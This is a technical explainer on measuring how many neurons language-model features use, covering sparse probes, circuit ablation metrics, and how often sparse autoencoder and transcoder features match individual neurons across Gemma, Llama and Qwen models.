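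Completely random directions are an easy baseline to beat. In a trained model, the neurons' output vectors and the learned features may both have larger components along the same few dimensions of the residual stream, which would raise the cosines between them even if no feature had a special relation to particular neurons. A stricter baseline uses random directions with the same mean and covariance as the learned features. Only a fit that clearly beats this baseline indicates that the feature depends on those particular neurons.

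Shabalin and Piotrowski also use a related calculation that covers the encoder as well as the decoder. For each transcoder feature, they score every neuron by adding two absolute cosine similarities, one between the feature's encoder and the neuron's input direction and one between the feature's decoder and the neuron's output vector, and pick the four neurons with the highest scores. They then use these four neurons to rebuild the encoder and the decoder separately, weighting each neuron by its cosine similarity, and compare each result with the original.

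They designed this as an extra term in a transcoder's training objective, so it had to be fast. They note that the weights are not optimal. For instance, the method counts overlapping neurons twice. To use it as a measurement, one could keep their rule for choosing the four neurons and refit the weights by least squares, which takes little extra computation for a single feature.

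## Measuring density with probes and ablations

A feature's weights show where its direction lies among the neurons. A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes activations as input, measures how many neurons suffice to recognise the feature. Ablation measures how many neurons the rest of the model relies on for that feature.

The three counts can differ. Suppose the earlier detector has equal weights on ten neurons, and each neuron fires whenever the feature is present and on 5 per cent of other inputs. Counting by weights gives ten neurons. But a majority vote among three of them gives false alarms on only 0.7 per cent of those other inputs, so someone satisfied with 99 per cent accuracy would count three. If later layers use only four of the ten, ablating the other six does not change the output, so the ablation count is four.

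A probe can also need more neurons than the feature's direction contains. If a second feature activates the same neuron, the probe has to use another neuron to tell the two apart. A neuron may also track a feature perfectly without any later layer using it, so a probe identifies one neuron while ablation identifies none.

### The procedure for a sparse probe

Gurnee and colleagues proposed k-sparse probing in 2023 to find out how many neurons language models use for features that people can name. The probe may read at most k neurons. For the word pair "social security", the procedure is as follows:

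1. Collect and label examples. These are 2,000 short passages that end in the pair, 4,000 that end in "social" and some other word, and 4,000 that end in some other word and "security".
2. Record the activation of every neuron in a layer on the last token of each passage.
3. Rank the neurons. A simple score is a neuron's average activation on passages with the pair minus its average on the others.
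4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the top k neurons a weight and adds a bias.
5. Test the result on passages that the fit did not use.
6. Repeat for other values of k and other layers, and plot the best layer's score against k.

The score is usually F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really contain the pair) with recall (the share of passages with the pair that the probe flags):

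F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Finding the best possible set of k neurons is NP-hard, but simple ranking does nearly as well as slower methods. Averaged over models and features, ranking neurons by the difference in averages gave an F1 of 0.832 with one neuron and 0.890 with eight. A solver that searched for the optimal set for up to one minute scored 0.831 and 0.902 and took about 180 times as long. Eight neurons chosen at random reached 0.755, so a score at k = 8 means little without this baseline.

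### Reading the curve

An idealised calculation shows how density affects the curve. Take three codes that each separate "present" from "absent" by 3.16 standard deviations in total, and suppose the probe always finds the neurons that belong to the code. Its error rates are:

| Neurons the probe reads | One neuron, shift of 3.16 | Ten neurons, shift of 1 | A thousand neurons, shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
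| 1 | 5.7% | 30.9% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 43.7% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 30.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Each curve levels off at the number of neurons in its code. In the thousand-neuron code, a probe that reads ten neurons does little better than guessing.

When individual neurons are more reliable, the accuracy curve levels off before all of the feature's neurons are included. In the ten-neuron detector, three neurons were enough for 99 per cent accuracy, so adding the other seven would barely raise the curve. A model may still need them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that later layers that compute with a feature benefit from a wide gap between the activations when it is present and when it is absent, and that a code with such a gap may use far more neurons than near-perfect classification requires.

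They therefore also plotted the probe's logistic loss, which penalises uncertain answers as well as wrong ones. For compound words in the early layers of a model with a billion parameters, the loss fell steadily as k grew, then levelled off at a fairly sharp bend. They suggest the bend may indicate how many neurons the model really uses. For these words, one to five neurons usually had a notably higher F1 than the rest, but each of the fifty best still scored well on its own. This looks like a small group of main neurons with a long tail of weaker ones.

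The same data show that the neuron axes matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that the fifty best neurons were better predictors than the fifty best directions from a random coordinate system.

### Compound words, languages and falsehoods

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting, and facts about people such as their occupation.

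"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" examined 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each one, it found many neurons that separated the pair almost perfectly from the near misses in the probing data. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The three neurons whose sum identifies "social security" also fire on unrelated phrases, some of which activate them more strongly than "social security" does.

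Word pairs suit this arrangement well because only one pair can end at any token. The model never has to detect two pairs at once, so it only has to distinguish a full signal from the partial signals that other pairs produce.

For features that describe a whole passage, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons, including some for French text and patent documents and one that responds to the keyword "return" only in Go code. They ablated such neurons to see whether the model uses them. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 43 times as many neurons. Although a one-neuron probe works in both models, the larger one depends far less on its French neuron.

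Sparse probes did poorly on some features. On a dataset of true and false statements, accuracy kept rising until k reached about 1,024, where it was 90 per cent in the best layer. One would expect this curve from a neuron-dense feature. However, Gurnee and colleagues had limited all their probes to the 1,024 most promising neurons in each layer, so the curve could not have continued further. They also doubt that the probe found a representation of falsehood, and think it detected a general pattern that accompanies unexpected words.

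### How scale changes the count

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models. Features for programming languages and facts about people became sparser as models grew, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest text features were sparsest in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Larger models learn rarer features, and some of these get their own neurons only once the model is big enough. Larger models can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs all of these neurons, so the broad feature looks denser even though each narrower feature has its own neuron.

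### Where probes mislead

The labels determine what a probe can detect. If the examples for a politician feature are politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will score well. If the examples are all names, a neuron for political content might score well. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the raw data. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

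Probes can also miss neurons. If two neurons carry the same information in the dataset, the sparsest probe will use only one of them. Finding the other requires removing the chosen neuron and probing again.

Finally, a successful probe is weak evidence about what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predict a person's gender, occupation and whether they are alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected how well the model answered questions about those facts. Either an earlier layer had already computed the fact and the neurons only responded to it, or other neurons could compensate for the loss.

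### The check on 1,500 word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and with transcoders. For each of 113 classification tasks, they chose the best single neuron and the best single transcoder feature. They compared the two by AUC, the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one. Neurons had a higher average AUC in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071.

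The transcoders did consistently better only on tasks built from Gurnee and colleagues' compound words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from a billion tokens of web text. They kept word pairs that occur at least 3,000 times and selected the 1,500 whose words appear together most often relative to chance. Each pair had 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 near misses containing only one of the two words.

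Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, which seems to show that they represent word pairs almost as well as transcoders do. Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single unit for each pair from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and found the context in ordinary text that activates it most strongly. That context contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and 0.0 per cent for neurons.

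The two results for neurons probably come from different probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not say how many neurons were used for the 0.988 figure. In their results for individual layers of Gemma 3 4B, the mean AUC ranges from 0.85 to 0.89 with one neuron and from 0.98 to 0.99 with eight. The check on contexts used one neuron per pair.

The 75.6 per cent does not hold for dictionaries in general either. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder whose training also rewards good reconstruction from a subset of its features reached 21.7 per cent. An ordinary transcoder with a similar AUC reached only 2.6 per cent, not far above the 0.6 per cent for neurons. Transcoders with nearly equal probing scores can therefore contain very different features. The rate for neurons also varies with the type of model. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on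 each token. Neurons in those small MLPs matched the pair in 20.1 per cent of cases.

### How a probe can succeed without a dedicated representation

A neuron that responds to many word pairs can score perfectly on a test that contains only one of them. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on "social security" and 499 other pairs, all equally common. The probing data contain "social security" and near misses such as "social media" and "airport security", none of which are among the other 499 pairs. The neuron's AUC is then 1. But in ordinary text, "social security" causes only one in 500 of its activations, so the context that activates it most strongly will almost always contain a different pair.

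A probe can also build the feature out of its parts. Suppose one neuron fires when the previous word is "social" and another when the current word is "security". Their sum is 2 for the pair and 1 when only one of the words matches, so a two-neuron probe with a threshold of 1.5 makes no errors. Even a search through ordinary text would not reveal a problem, because only the pair makes the sum reach 2. But the probe's threshold combines the two words, and the model itself may never do so. Checking this requires testing whether later layers respond to the pair in a way that their responses to the separate words do not explain.

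Even a layer with random weights can pass such tests, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, so a probe on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

The match rate of zero is also compatible with neurons representing the word pairs. Several polysemantic neurons can represent a pair by constructive interference, and because each one has other triggers, its strongest context need not contain the pair. The check rules out dedicated neurons for these pairs in the first layers of Gemma 3 4B, but not small groups of neurons. One could test for small groups by finding the contexts that give the highest weighted sum over a probe's eight neurons, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with the sum for "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that sparse probing is the wrong test for deciding which concepts a set of units represents.

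### Faithfulness and completeness

Ablation avoids the problem of features that are readable but unused, because it measures the model's own output. The usual approach is to choose a circuit and run the model with only that circuit working normally. One needs a number m that expresses the behaviour. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They measured m in four conditions: with the full model, with everything outside the circuit ablated, with the circuit itself ablated, and with every unit ablated. Then

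faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model without it gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Despite its name, completeness is better when it is low.)

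Completeness is meant to reveal backups. If two groups of neurons can each produce the right verb alone, a circuit with only one group has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other group still produces the right verb when the circuit is ablated.

When both scores are plotted against the number of units, a good circuit's faithfulness approaches 1 and its other score approaches 0 while the circuit is still small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons suppress the behaviour on balance.

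### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues applied this method to individual neurons in a study they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used a standard benchmark of sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Each beginning is paired with a version in which a plural subject becomes singular or a singular one becomes plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 to test it.

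Testing every possible set of neurons is infeasible, so Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by its estimated effect on m and took the highest-scoring ones. The simplest estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes with that activation. But the gradient can change between the two activations, so a common method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several steps from one to the other. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring a separate backward pass through the model.

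RelP, a method that they and another group developed at the same time, needs only one pass. It replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones that give the same output on the given sentence. It does this by holding constant the scaling factor in each normalisation layer, the attention pattern, and the sigmoid factor inside the Swish function.

That leaves the product in each gated neuron, which would be counted twice. If the gate value is 3, the linear value is 2 and the sigmoid factor is set to 1, the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate and 2 × 3 = 6 for the linear value, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so the scores again add up to the activation. RelP uses the linear version only to rank the neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

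With Integrated Gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP removed this remaining difference. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The advantage of activations over outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It persisted when the researchers chose neurons without using the paired sentences, and when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of to their average.

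The figure of 200 somewhat overstates the number of distinct neurons in the circuit, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. In their list for sentences like the one about the secretaries, for example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at the noun, at the preposition and at the last word before the verb.

The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections first. They needed on the order of 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to keep faithfulness above 80 per cent.

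Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of the verb "be". Neurons that matter at the noun are mostly in the middle layers and indicate the noun's number, while those that matter just before the verb are mostly in the last layers and indicate the verb's number. Neuron 12056 is harder to describe, because its negative activations respond to plural subjects in English and its positive activations respond, less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

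### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task that needs two steps of reasoning. They asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so the model had to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, to study this kind of question in another model.

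The researchers kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total for the model's five most likely answers. They also removed by hand 12 neurons that are always active and appeared in every circuit. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
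| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's answer for every group except "state", or five of the six. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. They also changed neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, on 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

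This is good evidence that single neurons and pairs of neurons can control identifiable steps. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron in the circuit, because the 23 neurons make up only 9 per cent of it and the researchers chose them for being easy to interpret. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily, and they call for principled ways of grouping neurons and better automatic descriptions. Their software was inefficient, though the method does not require loading an SAE into memory.

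### From a small circuit to a sparse feature

The 200-neuron result does count against the feature being spread over the whole layer. Suppose a layer of Llama 3.1 8B represented the number of the subject with normally distributed weights on all its 14,336 neurons, and later layers read it along the same direction. Each neuron's contribution would then be proportional to its squared weight. Recovering 90 per cent of the effect would take roughly the 6,400 neurons with the largest weights, and a circuit of 200 would recover far less.

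Less extreme cases remain possible, because the size of a circuit is a total over many features. A circuit of 200 neurons might contain 200 features with one neuron each, 20 features with ten each, or one feature with 150 neurons and 50 others with one each. At the position of the noun, the list for the sentences about secretaries contains 14 neurons from layers 12 to 25. The strongest accounts for 18 per cent of their summed absolute scores, and the top five account for 56 per cent. These neurons could all share a single number feature. But no layer contributes more than three of the 14, so they could equally form a series of sparse features that successive layers compute from one another.

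Contributions can also cancel. Suppose 200 neurons together add 4 to the score difference, another 3,000 add 6, and a further 3,000 subtract 6. The full model gives 4, the 200 neurons alone give 4, and the rest give 0, so faithfulness and completeness are both perfect. If all these neurons respond to the number of the subject, its representation involves 6,200 neurons, and the small circuit leaves out 97 per cent of them. Errors can also cancel when faithfulness is averaged over sentences. A circuit that gives too large a score difference on some sentences and too small a one on others may still have an average faithfulness of 1.

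Mean ablation also makes circuits smaller because it sets each ablated neuron to its average over the dataset, which preserves whatever all the sentences have in common. For example, every sentence in a pattern has the same information that a verb should come next, so a feature for it could involve thousands of neurons without adding any to the circuit. When the units are MLP neurons, attention layers also continue to work normally, so the count excludes anything they contribute directly.

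To measure one feature, one could apply the same idea within a single layer, using two sentences that differ only in that feature, such as a pair from the agreement benchmark. The model runs on the singular sentence, but k neurons in the layer are given their activations from the plural one. One then records the shift towards the plural verb as a fraction of the shift when all the layer's neurons get their plural activations. If ten neurons carry the feature, this fraction should approach 1 at about k = 10 and stay there for larger k, while a random set of ten neurons should produce almost no shift. Increasing k to the full layer would also reveal cancellation, because the fraction would rise above 1 or fall back as more neurons are included.

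## How many neurons learned features use, and whether the spread is real

In 2023, Nanda trained an SAE on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model and counted how many neurons each feature used. He expected many features to be fairly neuron-sparse, partly because he thought interpretable features were likely to involve few neurons. The SAE's task also seemed to favour such features. Only some of the layer's neurons fire on any one input, so an SAE should benefit from learning single neurons and small groups that fire together.

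By Nanda's cut-offs for the largest decoder weights, however, about 92.1 per cent of the features were dense, 3.9 per cent lay on one neuron and 4.0 per cent on about ten. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, he called this "pretty surprising". Yet almost every feature had a higher kurtosis than normally distributed weights would have. The highest excess kurtosis was about 1,700, close to the roughly 2,040 that a feature on exactly one neuron would have. The typical feature was therefore weighted towards some neurons, but its ten largest weights accounted for less than 35 per cent of its squared length.

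Nanda calculated these percentages after leaving out the roughly 60 per cent of features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of those features had nearly the same encoder direction, in which he found no meaning, and they hardly affected how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the dense features he counted make up only about 37 per cent of all the features the SAE learned.

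Nanda also could not rule out that the true features used far fewer neurons and that the SAE had added noise. Such noise can make a ten-neuron feature look spread over many neurons while its kurtosis stays high, so this explanation fits both of his measurements.

### Features that match no neuron

Bricken and colleagues examined a few features closely, partly to check that the SAE had not simply picked out a neuron that was already interpretable. They did not count neurons across their whole dictionary. One of the features they examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active.

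The Arabic feature has a weight of at least 0.1 in size on 27 of the model's 512 neurons, and the three largest of these weights are negative. Since the feature's direction has length 1, these 27 neurons hold at least 27 per cent of its squared length. A random direction would have only about 12 weights that large. The Arabic feature therefore relies on particular neurons more than chance would suggest, much like Nanda's high-kurtosis features, but no single neuron represents it.

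A single neuron could still have behaved like the feature if the other weights merely sharpened that neuron's response. To check this, the researchers looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and only one of those twenty was Arabic. The best correlation with a single neuron was 0.1 for the Hebrew feature and 0.18 for the feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

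The model also depends on the Arabic feature. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of examples, because the SAE's training never involved the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer from a different random seed, with its own SAE. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, and the Arabic feature reached 0.91. The same comparison between the two models' neurons gave a median of only 0.46. So two models can spread similar features over different neurons and still have those features fire on much the same tokens.

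However, this result is about when a feature fires, and a feature can fire on the right inputs even if its direction is noisy. Suppose two SAEs both detect Arabic through a dozen important neurons and add small random weights on the other 500. Their activations could agree closely even though most of the spread is noise. The researchers also chose features that are easy to check, so their examples show that some real features have no matching neuron, but not how common such features are.

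### Neuron features in 13 open transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how many learned features are copies of neurons. They examined 13 transcoders that other groups had published for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each feature, they computed two cosine similarities with every neuron in the layer, one between the feature's encoder and the neuron's input direction for either sign of its activation, and one between the feature's decoder and the neuron's output vector.

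In most of the transcoders, a separate cluster of features had high values on both measures for the same neuron. Features in this cluster count as neuron features. The cut-off is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others, because the gap between the cluster and the remaining features is at a different value in each transcoder.

A further measurement helps to judge these cut-offs. The researchers took features of Gemma 3 4B whose decoders closely matched a neuron's output vector but whose encoders matched its input direction to varying degrees, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires. The median AUC was about 0.66, not much better than guessing, when encoder similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, and about 0.98 when it was between 0.7 and 0.85. Features just above 0.6 may therefore resemble a neuron in their weights without closely tracking its activation.

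The next table gives results for the Gemma Scope transcoders at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with the cut-off at 0.6. Each dictionary has 262,144 features. For reference, the second column gives the share of features that would be neuron features if every neuron had exactly one for each sign of its activation.

| Model | One feature per neuron and sign | Neuron features in the dictionary | Neuron features among activations |
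|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The last column counts each firing of each feature once. It is much higher than the third column because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. In the dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, a feature picked at random will probably not match a neuron, but one picked from the features active on a given token probably will.

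The third column mostly reflects the size of the dictionary. In the three smaller models, the number of neuron features is close to the number of neurons, counting each neuron once per sign, so doubling the dictionary's width would roughly halve their share of its features. In two transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, neuron features make up 39.4 per cent of about 32,000 features and 16.2 per cent of about 131,000, but they account for similar shares of activations, at 64.9 and 59.2 per cent.

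Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise attribute the increase with model size to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. This explains only part of the increase, because the number of neurons roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of neuron features grows sixfold. The largest model's transcoder has about 2.3 neuron features for each neuron and sign, so it must have learned many near-copies of the same neurons.

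### Early and late layers

In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features' share of activations rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50 per cent around the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that many compound words are spread over polysemantic neurons in early layers.

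With a cut-off of 0.7, neuron features account for an average of 10 to 46 per cent of activations in the first half of each model, depending on the transcoder, and 14 to 59 per cent in the second half. Their share falls with depth in two of the 13 transcoders, those for Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 3 27B, the average over the second half is 55 per cent, well below the 82.8 per cent in the table, which comes from a single layer and the more lenient cut-off.

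The difference between early and late layers also appears in attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through the features that contributed to it. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38 per cent. In the first third, they never exceeded 33 per cent. Keeping only the most influential nodes left the late share about the same in most models and lowered the early share, so the neuron features common in late layers do influence the answer and aren't just active often.

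### The same layer with different dictionaries

The table's figures for Gemma 3 4B come from layer 22. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained their own transcoders on that layer, so we can see how much the result depends on the dictionary.

Some of these were TopK transcoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. In one with about 262,000 features, 64 of them active at a time, neuron features accounted for 19.6 per cent of activations at a cut-off of 0.7. A JumpReLU transcoder, in which each feature has its own learned threshold, gave about 47 per cent at the same cut-off. Gemma Scope, which describes the same 10,240 neurons as the other two, gave 63.8 per cent at a lower cut-off of 0.6.

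The Llama 3.1 8B transcoders have high shares and also use TopK, so other parts of the training procedure matter besides the activation rule. The researchers do not fully explain the cause. Anyone reporting that over half of a layer's active features are neurons therefore needs to name both the dictionary and the model.

### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary finds directions that the layer really uses, a second dictionary trained from another random seed should find most of them too. Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22. A feature counts as recurring if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

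The percentages below follow from their counts for three dictionary sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Activations from features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 20% |
| One million | 91% | 1% | 14% |

Almost all neuron features recur, but almost none of the other features do. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger raised the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000. The largest dictionary therefore found about as many recurring features as the layer has neurons, which is 20,480 when each sign counts separately.

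The researchers got the same result with SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output. In these SAEs, 83.4 per cent of the neuron-aligned features recurred in a second run, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others.

A direction that differs from run to run can still be meaningful, though it cannot precisely describe something in the layer. Suppose a layer represents a character's position in a line of text as a point on a smooth curve. One dictionary might place its features at characters 10, 20 and 30, and another at 15, 25 and 35. None of the directions would match, although both dictionaries describe the same curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention this possibility but do not settle it.

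### Traces of the starting weights

Part of the density of a transcoder's encoders comes from their random starting weights. In the TopK transcoders, the encoders of features without a matching neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, while those of neuron features had almost none. Individual similarities in the first group were spread almost evenly across the whole range.

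This also affects the test with two seeds. Suppose both runs learn exactly the same direction, but each encoder keeps a cosine similarity of c with its own random starting vector. Since the two starting vectors are nearly at right angles, the similarity between the final encoders is about

1 − c²

At the median of 0.48 this is 0.77, which passes the cut-off of 0.7. But if c is above 0.55, the two encoders cannot match even if their learned parts agree perfectly. Given the even spread of values, this limit probably affects a little under half of the features that don't match a neuron. The disagreement between seeds and the closeness to initialisation are therefore partly the same evidence. Subtracting each encoder's starting component before comparing the runs would separate them.

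Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting each encoder at the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with a little noise, instead of initializing it randomly. They trained the transcoder as before, and it reached the same loss faster. After training, 92 per cent of the encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 per cent after a random start.

So transcoders with very different encoders can do the training task equally well, and an encoder's density may reflect its starting weights more than the MLP layer. Changing the starting weights had less effect on the decoders. In a related comparison that kept 32 features active, the change raised the share of neuron features from 8 to only 30 per cent, because many features with neuron-like encoders still had decoders that pointed in other directions.

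### Comparing the transcoder with the layer's Jacobian

A further test uses no second training run. The Jacobian of an MLP layer is a matrix that gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate, for small changes around a particular token. A transcoder that works the way the layer does should have a similar Jacobian. For a transcoder, it is a simple sum over the features active on the token:

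J = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + …

Each term means that a small step in the input along the encoder e changes the output along the decoder d. Because the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum, one can compute it for only some of the features and compare the result with the layer's own Jacobian. The comparison uses the cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole Gemma Scope transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of six Gemma Scope transcoders, where the other features usually stayed around 0.1, except in the last few layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the original layer with only its most active neurons kept, as many as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, these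 neurons had an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

This is the most direct evidence that the features without a matching neuron do not describe the layer's computation. If 300 neurons together detected something and wrote out a result, a step along the feature's encoder should change the layer's output along its decoder, and the feature would add to the alignment.

But an alignment of 0.3 is modest even for the whole transcoder. Its square is 0.09, so the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9 per cent of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian. This is partly because a few dozen active features cannot reproduce a matrix to which thousands of neurons contribute. The test also covers only small changes. A feature may correctly describe the effect of replacing one word with another, which is a large change, and still get the local slopes wrong. The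 researchers did not check how well the Jacobian results carry over to such interventions.

To compare the effects on the whole model's predictions, the researchers replaced each MLP layer with its most active neurons and a linear correction to the output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though the neurons reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the linear correction partly to match the original model's predictions.

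### Addition and line breaks

Two behaviours that other researchers had already traced in detail allow a more concrete comparison between features and neurons. For one of them, addition, Feucht and colleagues had found that 28 neurons in layer 18 help Llama 3.1 8B add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. In one of the three transcoders they examined, which had about 131,000 features, they found 87 such features. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output vector and 24 matched one less closely.

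Removing all 87 features lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, nearly as much as removing the neurons did. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard these 24 as artefacts of incomplete training.

The figures do not quite support this reading. If the 24 features did nothing, removing them along with the 63 should leave accuracy at about 75 per cent. If all these results come only from removing the features, the drop to 30.6 per cent suggests that the 24 can partly compensate for the loss of the 63. Each group might then look dispensable when tested alone. One could check this by removing the 63 along with other features of the same strength as the 24, and comparing the drop in accuracy.

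The other behaviour is counting characters to predict where a line will break. Some features of Gemma 3 4B respond most at a particular distance from the start of the line. Among the eight clearest examples in layer 20, seven followed the response of a single neuron, and most of these also matched it in their weights. A looser search across all layers found 142 such features, but only 27, or 19 per cent, were neuron features. Many of the 142 had no sharp peak, so the share of neuron features among well-defined position features is probably between 19 per cent and seven in eight.

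### Evidence that some of the spread is real

The same study provides the strongest evidence against dismissing the remaining features. In a JumpReLU transcoder for layer 22, about 67,000 features recurred in a second run, and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. That is more than a quarter of the live non-neuron features, compared with 3 per cent in a TopK transcoder of the same width. Most of these encoders had also moved well away from their random starting directions.

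The paper's claim that only neuron features are stable holds for its TopK transcoders but not for this one. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the large stable set but do not explain it. It could include features on four or ten neurons as well as truly dense ones. It could also include directions that the training method favours regardless of what the MLP layer does. Training two JumpReLU transcoders on a layer with shuffled weights would be an obvious control for this. Bricken and colleagues ran such a control for their SAE. When they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer, the SAE found many features for single tokens but few others that made sense.

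Transcoders also have features for specific word pairs that have no dedicated neuron in Gemma 3 4B, and at least two of their features for "red" seem to combine neurons with several meanings each. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these cleaner features.

Another measurement suggests that features without a matching neuron often still depend on only a few neurons. For every feature that fired at least ten times, the researchers found the neuron closest to it in weights and checked how often that neuron was among the layer's 128 most active when the feature fired. In Gemma Scope this happened 63 per cent of the time, and in 75 per cent of cases at least one of the next three closest neurons was among the 128. A neuron chosen at random would be among them about 1 per cent of the time.

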